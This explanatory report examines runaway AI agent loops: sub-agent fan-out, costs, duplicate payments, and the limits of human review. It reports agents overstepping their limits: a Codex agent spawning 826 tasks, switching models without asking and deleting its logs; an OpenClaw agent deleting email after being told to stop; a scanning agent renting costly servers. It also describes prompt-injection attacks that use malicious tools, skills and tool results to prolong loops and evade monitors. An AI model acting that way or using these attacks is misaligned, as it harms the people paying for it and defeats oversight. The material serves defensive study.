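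It is at least possible for two agents to spend $47,000 in 11 days if they re-send very long histories without caching. If each reply took 10 seconds, two agents taking turns could exchange about 95,000 replies in that time. Each reply would then have to cost about 49 cents, enough for 165,000 input tokens at $3 per million, the price of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The $25,658 in weekly bills would require about 90,000 tokens a reply.

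The story reasonably illustrates a clarification loop that no limit interrupted. It can't show what such loops typically cost or how often they occur, and the published weekly bills add up to only 55% of the headline figure.

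## Agents that start other agents

An agent that starts *sub-agents* adds loops that run at the same time, whereas two agents in conversation mostly take turns, so their exchange grows one reply at a time. If the sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, the number of loops can multiply with every layer. The number of sub-agents one agent starts is its *fan-out*.

### How an agent hands over a task

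A coding agent asked to check a large project for security faults could read every file itself, or it could act as a *parent* and give parts of the job to sub-agents. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains how this works in Claude Code. The parent's model makes a tool call with a type of sub-agent and a message describing the task, such as "check the login code". Claude Code then builds a new context from that message, the sub-agent's own instructions, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the project's code. It normally leaves out the parent's conversation and the files the parent has read.

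A sub-agent runs in its own agent loop and makes its own paid model calls. When it finishes, the program passes its last reply to the parent agent as a report. By default, a parent in Claude Code keeps working while the sub-agent runs and receives the report on a later turn.

A sub-agent's work appears in the parent's transcript as one tool call with a short description. The sub-agent may take 100 turns while the parent's count rises by one, so a cap that counts only the parent's turns doesn't effectively limit the job.

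In Codex, a sub-agent is a persistent thread in a tree of threads (Shi, *Codex Source Dive (III)*). Its parent can send it further instructions, which the user may not be able to read. After Codex began encrypting messages between agents in June 2026, a developer complained that this removed the readable record of delegated tasks (ignatremizov, *Regression*).

### How the number of agents grows

If each agent starts m others on average, the first layer contains m sub-agents on average, the second m², the third m³, and so on. Counting the original agent, the expected total is

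1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

as long as m is below 1. That gives 2 agents when m is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When m is 1 or more, the expected total has no ceiling.

The number of agents varies widely around the average. Suppose each agent, including each sub-agent, has a 10% chance of splitting its task among five sub-agents and otherwise works alone. Each agent then starts 0.5 others on average (m = 0.5), and the average run has 2 agents, but 90% of runs have only one and the rest average 11. If the chance of splitting is 18%, the average run has 10 agents, and at 20% the average is infinite.

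At 30%, about four-fifths of runs would still end on their own, most of them without starting any sub-agents. The other fifth would keep growing until something external stopped them. A developer who tried the system five times would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no runaway runs.

In practice, m should fall from layer to layer because the tasks get smaller. But a sub-agent may also inherit whatever made its parent delegate. According to a copy of Codex's tool instructions on CSDN, a Chinese developer site, a new agent has the same tools as its parent and can start sub-agents of its own. OpenAI says a sub-agent also inherits its parent's model and reasoning effort unless someone sets them. OpenAI's hosted agent, ChatGPT Work, has a top effort setting called Ultra that lets the model delegate without being asked.

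A depth limit gives the total a ceiling, provided there is also a limit on fan-out. If each agent can start at most b others, and sub-agents can exist at most d layers below the original, the total is at most

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

| Most sub-agents each agent can start | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 |
| 6 | 7 | 43 | 259 |
| 20 | 21 | 421 | 8,421 |

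Most products limit how many sub-agents can run at the same time rather than b in this sense, so a parent can start another as soon as one finishes. If 20 can run at once and each task takes five minutes, a session could run 240 sub-agents an hour, or 5,760 a day. This limit stops the number from multiplying, but the total still rises while the session runs.

### Default limits in Codex and Claude Code

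In November 2026, Claude Code allowed three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation and 20 sub-agents running at once. Anthropic stated that there was no limit on the total over a session. If the model tried to start a twenty-first while 20 were running, it received an error with an instruction not to retry. Claude Code didn't enforce the limit of 20 in sessions that used a setting called ultracode. A finished sub-agent that was resumed counted toward the 20, but Claude Code didn't check whether there was room for it.

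Codex had tighter limits in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, it allowed one layer of sub-agents and six open agent threads, and it started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked. OpenAI warned that raising the depth limit could turn broad instructions to delegate into "repeated fan-out". By September, the documentation no longer listed a depth setting. It still listed a cap on open threads, with a default chosen by Codex, and project instructions could now trigger delegation too. Users couldn't work out the largest possible tree of agents from this documentation.

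A limit that applies to each agent, rather than to the whole session, lets the total grow with every layer of sub-agents. OpenClaw, another agent framework, allows each agent five active children by default. If a user permits three layers, as many as 155 sub-agents can be active at once (5 + 25 + 125). A session-wide limit of 20 would hold the total to 20 regardless of the number of layers.

### What a sub-agent inherits

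Some programs start a sub-agent with a copy of the parent's conversation so that its context includes earlier decisions. If 100 sub-agents each start with a 200,000-token history, they process 20 million tokens before doing any work. *The 272K Tripwire* (Vaughan, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones, so starting these sub-agents would cost $100 without caching or $10 with it. As with GPT-6 Astra, both prices double for requests over 272,000 tokens. Starting the same number of sub-agents with 300,000-token histories, which are 50% longer, would therefore cost three times as much.

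The sub-agents also resend that history on every turn. If a thread already holds 200,000 tokens and a job needs 100 more turns, each adding 2,000 tokens, a parent that does all the work itself sends 29.9 million input tokens. If ten sub-agents inherit the history and take ten turns each, they send 20.9 million in total. If each starts with only 10,000 tokens instead, the total is 1.9 million.

So delegation can save a lot by replacing one long context with several short ones, but most of that saving disappears when sub-agents inherit the parent's context. The comparison leaves out the parent's own turns, and it slightly overstates the saving from fresh sub-agents, since they may need extra turns to find out what the parent already knew.

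Claude Code starts sub-agents with a fresh context unless the model or user chooses a *fork*, which inherits the conversation. Codex sub-agents appear to inherit the parent's conversation by default. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a user compared two overnight runs on two machines with the same set-up. The run that started 360 sub-agents from a long-running thread used 2.6 times as many tokens as the run that started 352 from a new session.

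Two runs are weak evidence, since even repeated runs of the same task often differ twofold. A reply in the same discussion gives better evidence for the explanation. The commenter used Codex to examine Codex's source code and found that a setting called `fork_turns`, which controls how much of the conversation a sub-agent receives, defaults to "all". The copy omits some material, such as reasoning and traces of tool calls, so it is shorter but no longer matches the parent's text. The sub-agent may therefore be unable to use the parent's cache.

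According to another post in the discussion, no configuration option changes this default. Users can only tell the model to request less history each time it delegates, and the model might not do so.

Letting sub-agents inherit the parent's model can be as expensive as letting them inherit its conversation. In *5.6 Custom agent profile + model selector not functioning*, a user describes assigning cheaper models to simpler work. The parent replied with a list of which model it would use for each task. A couple of hours later, the user's weekly allowance had fallen from 100% to 69%, and the logs showed that every sub-agent had run on GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort. Sol costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Terra and five times as much as Luna, two of the models in the user's plan. The parent may have been unable to choose the sub-agents' models. Another forum post, *Codex cli can no longer spawn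 subagents with specific models or reasoning*, shows a version of the tool that let the parent set only a task name, a message and `fork_turns`.

Sub-agents' reports also add to the cost. If 100 sub-agents each return 2,000 tokens, the parent agent's context grows by 200,000 tokens, which the parent resends on every later turn. Anthropic recommends sub-agents partly because they keep bulky output out of the main conversation, but that works only if their reports are short.

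### One prompt, 826 tasks

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), published on the aggregator site Auton AI News, describes a far larger case. On 10 July 2026, a user asked a test version of Codex to check the user interface of one part of a product. The agent created 826 child tasks and switched from GPT-5.5 to the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol on its Ultra setting, without asking the user to confirm either step. The work spread from the interface to servers, login, security audits and release preparation. The user had no spending cap or alerts, and Cross reports an estimated cost of $78,000.

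No first-hand report from the user and no reply from OpenAI appears to be public, so the $78,000 estimate deserves caution. Cross reports that one group of 104 tasks used 147.9 billion tokens, according to counters on the user's machine. At Sol's price for cached input, those tokens would cost about $74,000, leaving only about $4,000 of the estimate for the other 722 tasks. At the full input price, they would cost $740,000. The estimate may therefore be little more than a local token count multiplied by a list price, and the user's actual bill could be very different.

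The token count is hard to believe, at 1.4 billion tokens per task. At the averages Zhu and colleagues measured, each task would need around 12,000 turns, or almost four days of continuous work. That is possible, since Cross doesn't give the length of the run. But if each child's counter also included usage copied from its parent's thread, the total would count the same tokens many times.

How the 826 tasks arose is also unclear. One parent could have started all of them in succession, even under the June limits of one layer and six open threads. Or each agent could have started about nine others, which gives 820 agents after three layers below the first. A depth limit would have prevented only the second case. Cross writes that the agent deleted most of its logs, and that the user recovered about 2,550 older threads but not the detailed records of what happened in them. Cross attributes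 the incident to a failure to keep the agent within the scope of its task, which is plausible but cannot be tested without those records.

In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. A low rate per agent matters more when a run has many agents. If one agent in a hundred oversteps, a run with 826 agents will contain about eight that do, and any of them may start more agents to continue the unwanted work.

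Vaughan's *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* cites a bug report from June 2026 in which simple code reviews used up a weekly Codex allowance 20 to 50 times faster than normal. The user's logs showed 632 session loops active within one second, but these probably weren't 632 separate agents, because the logs also showed only 248 new sessions over two days. Vaughan advises against letting Codex delegate on its own initiative without a token budget that all its agents share.

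A small number of agents can also run up a large bill. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, rulestack describes a single prompt that led to 23 hours of work. Of those tokens, 2.34 billion were used by 22 "teammates", long-lived sessions that Claude starts and supervises, an average of about 106 million each. If nearly all 3.57 billion tokens were cache reads on Claude Fable 5.2, they would cost around $700. Claude Code's limit of 20 running sub-agents doesn't apply to teammates, which have their own limits.

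### What parallel agents buy

Agents are run in parallel mainly for speed. Ten independent checks of six minutes each take one agent an hour, while ten agents can finish them in six minutes, plus the time the parent needs to assign the work and combine the results. The gain shrinks quickly when part of the job can't be divided. If 12 minutes of that hour have to happen in sequence, ten agents need almost 17 minutes, which makes them 3.6 times as fast as one.

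Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users managed at least three agents at once at some point each week.

Some evidence suggests that parallel agents also produce better results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4 directed several sub-agents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal test of research questions. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat and single agents about 4 times as many, so the multi-agent systems used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents.

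Much of that gain may have come from the extra tokens rather than from the division of labour. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A fairer comparison would give the single agent the same number of tokens, although it may not use them well once its context is full. The models are also more than a year old. Research questions suit parallel work unusually well because several agents can search at once without interfering with one another. Even so, early versions of the system sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question.

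More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)*, Willison gave Codex a prompt for a computer game that he had earlier given Claude Fable 5. Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that uses many sub-agents, and he thought it made a much better game. The two systems used different models, so the sub-agents may not have been the reason. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, every agent ran on the same model, and teams did worse than single agents.

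Whether delegation helps depends largely on how much the parts of a job have to share. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a sub-agent that hasn't seen the earlier discussion when the user wants an unbiased review. It suggests staying in the main conversation for a quick edit, or for work whose planning and testing draw on the same details. OpenAI advises starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, such as exploring code or summarising documents, because agents that edit the same code at the same time can create conflicts that someone has to resolve.

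## Repeated actions and the speed of human review

A wasted model call only costs money, but a tool call can pay a supplier, delete a file or email a customer, and stopping the agent does not undo these actions. The harm from a runaway loop therefore depends partly on whether repeating an action repeats its effect and on how many actions the agent takes before a person intervenes.

### How a lost confirmation leads to a second payment

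Suppose a company asks its agent to pay a $4,000 invoice. The payment tool sends the request and the bank makes the transfer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. After 30 seconds the tool reports a timeout. The agent would have received the same error if the request had never reached the bank, so it can't tell whether it has paid. It may pay the supplier twice if it tries again, or leave the invoice unpaid if it gives up.

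Retries do no harm when the action is *idempotent*, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Looking up an exchange rate 243 times leaves the rate unchanged. Small differences in a command can determine whether it is idempotent. Repeating "delete message 8812" has no further effect, but repeating "delete the oldest message" removes another message each time. Similarly, "set the number of servers to five" is safe to repeat, while "start five servers" adds five more each time.

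If every request reaches the bank, the earlier retry formula also gives the expected number of payments, once the chance that an attempt fails is replaced by the chance that a confirmation is lost. When 1% of confirmations are lost, the company pays about one invoice in a hundred twice. When all are lost, it pays on every attempt, so three nested retry layers with three attempts each can turn a $4,000 invoice into 27 payments totalling $108,000.

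### Idempotency keys and reworded requests

Payment services commonly prevent this with an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. The bank stores the key with the payment's result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money. The bank has to save the key and the payment in one step, because a crash between the two could leave a payment with no key on record. It also has to keep the key longer than any retry could take to arrive.

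These keys work reliably when a network client retries, because it sends the same key each time. They can fail when the model retries with a new tool call. If the tool creates a new key for each call, the bank treats the second attempt as a new payment. The tool could instead compute the key from the text of the call, but the key would change if the model wrote "Invoice 1182" the first time and "Payment for inv. 1182" the second.

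Asking the model to supply the key doesn't solve the problem, because the model would have to copy it from earlier in the context, and compaction may have removed it. A restarted run or a second sub-agent would never have had the key in its context.

A better key identifies the debt, for example by combining the supplier's account number with the invoice number, which the program reads from the company's records. That key stays the same however the model words its request. But it can also block a genuine payment, because two instalments on one invoice would share a key and the bank would ignore the second. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what counts as the same action.

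Many actions, such as sending a customer an apology, don't come with a number that identifies them, and the model may word the apology differently on each attempt. A program can instead limit how many messages it sends to one person, much as email programs limit out-of-office replies. It can also check the "sent" folder before retrying, but this works only if the first message appears there before the retry begins.

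### Five servers to scan a hobby network

Duplicated effects may explain a cloud bill that Lan Tian (2026) describes in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. Lan Tian is a member of DN42, a private network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May 2026, an account that introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" asked the administrators to register it so it could index the network. Its user had given it access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account. The members told it to read the registration guide.

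*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post that draws on Lan Tian's account, reports that the agent then proposed to scan a block of about 10³⁶ addresses every hour and started five large AWS servers with a combined speed of 100 gigabits a second. One member estimated that scanning one small part of the block would take about a thousand years at that speed. Many members' connections ran at 1 gigabit a second or less, so the traffic could have knocked them offline. The agent reminded the members that its servers were already running and "consuming credits with each passing hour".

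The operator shut the agent down after about a day, writing "the cost too high and much charges on card". The members then received an email requesting donations towards an AWS bill of $6,531.30. Kelly reports on the website of Waxell, which sells controls for agents, that AWS later cut the bill to $1,894. The operator blamed repeated deployments of one template, a file that lists the resources AWS should create. Each deployment created another set of servers and supporting services.

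That explanation fits the prices, since five servers of this type rent for roughly $250 to $350 a day, far less than either version of the bill. AWS also doesn't allow two sets of resources with the same name in the same region, so the agent probably chose a new name or region each time. The name could have served as an idempotency key if the agent had kept it the same.

Parts of the story are hard to check because the bill and its cause come from the operator, and Kelly notes that the public can't see the agent's original request or the donation email. One DN42 member suspected a scam from the first message, and the appeal for donations is consistent with that. Members also deliberately wasted the agent's tokens and server time once they judged the scan malicious, so the agent's own mistakes may account for only part of the cost.

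According to Lan Tian, the operator noticed the problem from several credit card charges. Outsiders don't know whether the operator had set up any alerts. The operator planned to start a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key and a lower scanning speed. A key that can't create servers would be more useful than a lower scanning speed, because it would block new servers even if the model misjudged the task again.

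### How many actions happen before a halt

Three delays determine how far a loop gets before a person stops it:

actions before a halt = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

The accounting agent that Churchill describes made about 15,000 calls in an hour, or 250 a minute. If someone takes six minutes to notice a loop at that speed, three to decide what to do and one to stop it, the agent makes 2,500 calls in those ten minutes. The table compares that agent with one that takes a single action every 28 seconds, the average length of a turn in the developers' logs discussed earlier.

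| Total delay | One action every 28 seconds | 15,000 actions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 21 | 2,500 |
| 1 hour | 129 | 15,000 |
| 12 hours | 1,543 | 180,000 |
| 6 p.m. Friday to 9 a.m. Monday | 8,100 | 945,000 |

The delays in human review add up, so shortening a small one barely reduces the total. If nobody notices a loop for 12 hours, cutting the time taken to decide what to do from three minutes to one reduces the total delay by less than 0.3%. Slowing the agent reduces the number of actions proportionally, whatever the delay. During a ten-minute delay, an agent limited to ten actions a minute takes 100 actions, compared with 2,500 at 250 a minute.

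Reviewing every action takes far more people than monitoring for problems. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per action can check 120 an hour, so keeping up with a loop that takes 15,000 actions an hour would require 125 reviewers working without a break. Covering nights and weekends with staff on 40-hour weeks would require 525. A single reviewer would be 14,880 actions behind after one hour, which is about three weeks' work.

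This arithmetic assumes that the agent acts first and the reviewer checks afterwards. If the program waits for approval before each action, one reviewer limits the loop to 120 actions an hour, however fast the agent is. The agent then loses most of its speed advantage, which gives people a strong reason to approve without reading or to turn off the approval prompts.

### Where the delays come from

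Spending alerts often arrive late. AWS updates its budget figures up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that customers may overspend before a notice reaches them. The underlying billing data can also be a day old, since AWS promises to update it only once a day. *Cost management* (2025), from the cloud database company Snowflake, describes an option to refresh budgets hourly at extra cost. Even hourly updates could have been too slow for the accounting agent, which ran up its bill in less than an hour.

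A company's dashboards may look healthy while an agent repeats an action. They typically track errors, response times and whether the servers are running, and an agent that successfully pays the same invoice 40 times affects none of these. The extra traffic may even look like customer growth. Microsoft, which built a cost-control system for agents called TokenOps, describes the same problem with spending, in which each call looks normal and the monthly bill doesn't identify the run that caused the increase.

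Once someone notices a possible runaway loop, deciding what to do also takes time. The run may be productive, and stopping it may leave orders half processed. The person who notices may also have no authority over the agent. DN42's members objected to the scan on the day the agent proposed it, but only the operator could shut the agent down.

Killing the program may not end its effects. A server keeps running after the agent that rented it has stopped, and emails may still be waiting in a queue. An operating system may restart the program automatically, as one did during the overnight loop of welcome messages. When TokenOps halts a run, it blocks every later call in that run until an operator lifts the halt, so a restarted process can't resume the same work.

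### Stop messages that did not stop the agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was using the agent framework OpenClaw to sort her email. She noticed a problem within minutes but couldn't stop it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots.

Yue had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and according to Yue, the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent then began deleting email, and one of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

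At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she told the agent not to do it, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she repeated this in capitals. It carried on each time, and she had to run to the computer it was on.

Yue's messages may have failed because the program held them until the agent finished its current work, so the model didn't receive them in time. Or the model may have received them and continued anyway. The screenshots don't show which happened. In both cases, Yue was sending text to the model when she needed a control that acted on the program, such as a button that ends the process or cuts off its access to the mailbox.

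Yue also gave compaction as the explanation, but she wasn't sure it was complete. When someone suggested that other instructions might have encouraged the agent to act on its own, she replied that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A remaining instruction of that kind could have made the loss of "don't action" more damaging.

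Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports the loss of hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them. At least one command moved messages to the trash, where users can normally recover them for a time, so the loss may not have been permanent.

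The case also shows that counting actions can understate how much damage even a slow agent does in a few minutes, because a single command can delete a whole batch of messages. For an agent like this one, the rate in the formula should be the number of emails deleted per minute. Read-only access to the mailbox would have enforced Yue's instruction, because compaction alters the context but not the agent's permissions.

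### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws mostly on data from Claude Code, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn here covers everything the agent does between starting work and stopping, which typically takes about 45 seconds.

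Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they move from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But when nobody checks steps beforehand, there is also more to interrupt, so a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision. Telling the difference would require knowing how many runs needed an interruption and didn't get one.

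About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which is the category closest to a runaway loop. All of them required someone to be at the computer, so they are a poor guide to what happens when an agent runs overnight.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. It used Claude to judge each call and found some human involvement in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, probably in part because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. These figures are a loose measure of human review, since a person can be involved without approving the particular action, and some companies may review work in ways the tool calls don't reveal.

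Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment on whether people catch dangerous actions when a program does ask them. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

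The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary developer and may have been less careful. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have had the opposite effect. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval as the default, which gave it a reason to publish a low figure for humans. Willison (2026) had predicted a serious security disaster involving coding agents that year, but accepts that constant prompts cause fatigue.

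Data from ordinary use suggest the same problem. Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, though that alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some products now let a second model approve actions in place of the user.

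The experiment used one obviously dangerous command, but a runaway loop may repeat a command that looks fine each time. If a reviewer catches each harmful action with probability c, independently of the others, an average of 1/c − 1 harmful actions get through before the first refusal. That is about 5 actions at the early-session catch rate of 17% and 19 at the late-session rate of 5%.

In practice, more repeated actions might get through review, because someone who has approved ten payments to a supplier will probably approve the eleventh. An approval prompt that shows only the current payment doesn't show that it is the eleventh. Adding a count, such as "11th payment to this supplier today", would make the repetition much easier to spot.

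### Choosing what to review

Approving every action makes most sense when an agent acts slowly and a mistake would be serious. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. When a coding agent reads files and runs tests all day, nearly every approval prompt is for something harmless, so the reviewer may have stopped reading them by the time a dangerous one appears.

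Reviewing a random sample can catch a fast loop with very few people. If an agent takes 15,000 actions an hour and each check takes 30 seconds, one reviewer can check 0.8% of the actions. If all the actions are needless repeats and the reviewer can see the agent's recent history, the first check may reveal the loop. Even a reviewer who recognised the problem in only 5% of checks would need 20 checks on average. Those would take ten minutes, during which the agent would carry out 2,500 actions.

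Sampling works badly when harmful actions are rare. If one action in a thousand is harmful, the agent takes 15 harmful actions an hour, but the reviewer finds one only about every eight hours. By then the agent has taken about 125 of them. Sampling afterwards also can't prevent harmful actions, so it suits actions that someone can undo.

Reviewing only irreversible actions looks much more manageable. In its analysis, Anthropic classified only 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 15,000 calls an hour, that would be 120 an hour, as many as one reviewer can handle. Fewer prompts might also help reviewers stay alert, although the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

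That 0.8% is an average over many kinds of agent, but a runaway loop tends to repeat one kind of action, so the share of irreversible actions in a particular loop could easily be 0% or 100%. If an agent gets stuck sending emails, every action needs review. Requiring approval would still help, provided the program waits for it, because the loop would slow to the reviewer's pace.

Deciding which actions are irreversible is also hard. An operator can shut down a rented server but can't get back the rent already owed. Restoring one email from the trash is easy, but sorting out thousands of wrongly moved messages could take days. A useful rule therefore has to account for the number of actions and their cost, as well as whether each can be undone.

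People seem to pay more attention to plans than to requests for permission to take a single action. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of those requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably turned down for their approach rather than any danger, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans. A plan also needs only one review per run, before the agent acts. DN42's members saw what was wrong with the scan as soon as they read the agent's proposal, and the operator might have too.

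Plan review fails if the agent can act without approval, as Yue's agent did. It also can't reveal duplicate actions, because the plan "pay invoice 1182" looks the same whether the agent then pays once or 27 times. The approved plan therefore needs limits that the program enforces. For the invoice agent, a person could approve the list of invoices, and the program could allow one payment per invoice number and hold any further payment until someone approves it. A reviewer could then sample the agent's reversible work, such as filing receipts, instead of approving each step.

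## Attacks that prolong a loop on purpose

Most of the loops described so far started by accident, but an outsider can also start or prolong one deliberately by getting the agent to read suitable text. This works because the model's next action depends partly on the documents, messages and tool results in its context. Researchers have done this repeatedly in tests, reporting usage from a few times to thousands of times the normal level. They measured the increases in different ways, and the largest require the attacker to control one of the agent's tools.

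### What the attacker wants

If a company's support agent reads every customer ticket, an attacker could submit one with text that leads the model to keep rechecking its answer. The company, not the attacker, pays for each extra model call. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls this *denial of wallet*, a term from research on cloud services that charge by use.

A spending cap limits the bill, but it may let an attacker cut off genuine customers, because the agent stops answering once its budget is used up. An attacker may also want to use up the provider's capacity, since a server generating long replies for one customer has less capacity for others.

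In a traditional denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a server with more traffic than it can handle, usually from many machines, and the victim can try to block the senders. An attack on an agent loop may need only one document, because the victim's own agent makes the extra requests. The agent uses the victim's account and has permission to make these requests, so filtering incoming traffic doesn't stop them.

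In their study of loops without effective bounds, Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit prompts, documents, web addresses, issue reports and tickets, but can't change the agent's code, configuration or trusted tools. This access is often enough to prolong a loop, because outside text can influence both tool results and the model's output. In 28 of the 68 flaws they confirmed, a tool's result controls whether the program retries, and in 26 the model's output controls when the loop ends. For example, an outsider could exploit the planner described earlier with a request whose plan never parses. Hou and colleagues found the flaws by reading source code and did not attack the running programs.

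### When the attacker controls a tool

Many agents connect to outside tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a shared standard for describing tools and exchanging requests and results. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one of those tools belongs to an attacker.

The researchers made malicious versions of 185 ordinary tools, changing only the text that the model reads. Each tool kept its name and eventually returned the correct result, but its replies first led the model through a series of further calls, each requiring a long stretch of filler text. An automated search improved the wording. The researchers then gave six models, including Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B, 464 questions from two tool-use benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. Everything ran in a simulator with fixed tool results.

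With normal tools, the models wrote an average of 87 to 1,298 tokens per question, depending on the model and benchmark. With malicious tools, they wrote 57,255 to 90,298. The headline 658-fold increase comes from Mistral Large on BFCL, where the average rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. It was the largest increase only because the normal answers were so short, since 57,255 was the lowest average under attack among the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The smallest increase was 65.5-fold.

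These multipliers cover only output tokens, but the bill also includes input tokens. If the same thing happened on Claude Fable 5.2, with a starting context of 10,000 tokens, six tool calls and caching, one question would cost about $3 instead of 11 cents, or 28 times as much.

In 76% to 96% of runs, the attack succeeded and the agent still gave the right answer. Agents with normal tools answered correctly 84% to 100% of the time. A company that checks only final answers would therefore have little reason to investigate.

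Checks on the input missed the attack too. The user's question was genuine, so Zhou and colleagues also applied a filter to the tool's replies. The filter scored text by how improbable it was under a language model, which helps to catch gibberish. The malicious replies scored between 11 and 15, far below the filter's thresholds of 39 to 94. The researchers also asked each model to watch its own behaviour for anything suspicious, and had two safety models read the full record of each run. Each of these monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. The long calls looked like a required part of using the tool, and the safety models were checking for harmful content, which the runs did not contain. The attack would have been much easier to detect by comparing token counts with normal use.

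The attack also slowed other work on the same machine. When the researchers ran an ordinary job alongside it, the job's speed fell by about half, and by 65% in one case. The long runs filled between 35% and 74% of the GPU memory reserved for text in progress, compared with less than 1% normally. The slowdown matters most to companies that run their own models, because they bear it directly.

### The same method in a real product

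A simulator leaves out much of what a real agent can do. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) tried a similar attack on a working OpenClaw installation with real billing. They hid it in a *skill*, a package of instructions and scripts that a user installs to teach an agent a new task. Anyone can publish a skill in OpenClaw's public registry.

The increases were far smaller, with total input rising by 2.7 to 16.4 times across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and output by at most 15.6 times. One reason is that these agents could use a command line, so they wrote short scripts to produce the filler instead of writing it token by token. In the most demanding version of the attack, Gemini wrote only 1,273 tokens, and most of its extra usage came from rereading the context on additional turns.

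OpenClaw also sends a lot of text with every request, so even a normal request used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens. The largest bill under attack was $1.01, for a request to Claude that normally cost 19 cents. This is an upper limit because the calculation ignores discounts for cached text. About 91% of Gemini's input under the heaviest attack came from the cache.

The $1.01 run also failed to return the expected result, which might have alerted the user. Whether a user notices a successful attack depends on the interface. A chat window may show every tool call, while a terminal may show only a progress message. A scheduled run may go unseen until someone reads the logs. One attacked Gemini run took 56 seconds longer than a matched normal run, a delay many users would probably attribute to a slow service.

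### Altered replies from an approved tool

An attacker who takes over a service the agent already uses doesn't need anyone to install anything new. Zhang and colleagues studied this case. For example, the attacker might change only the results returned by a document search tool that the company has approved. A list of approved tools doesn't stop this attack, because the tool is on the list.

In one small test, researchers added 400 tokens of padding to the first of three pages that an agent running on GPT-5.5 retrieved. The agent finished its task normally, but each of its three later calls contained about 400 extra tokens, so the customer paid for the same padding three times. When the researchers padded every page, the last call contained 1,214 extra tokens, which would cost about a cent on Fable 5.2 without caching.

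The main experiment added text that encouraged the agent to keep calling the tool. Over 243 runs on six families of models, including normal runs for comparison, the largest reported increase was 14,293 times. This figure is a session's total input divided by the input of its first call, so any long session scores highly. The healthy 100-turn run from the earlier example, which starts with 10,000 tokens and sends 10.9 million in total, would score 1,090.

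The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive normal one, although the normal sessions had a different task. In a separate test where all sessions lasted four turns, attacked sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as normal ones. So padding alone adds little to the cost over a few turns, and most of the increase comes from keeping the agent running. Some models stopped early. For example, all nine runs of the simplest attack on Llama 3.3 70B ended within two turns.

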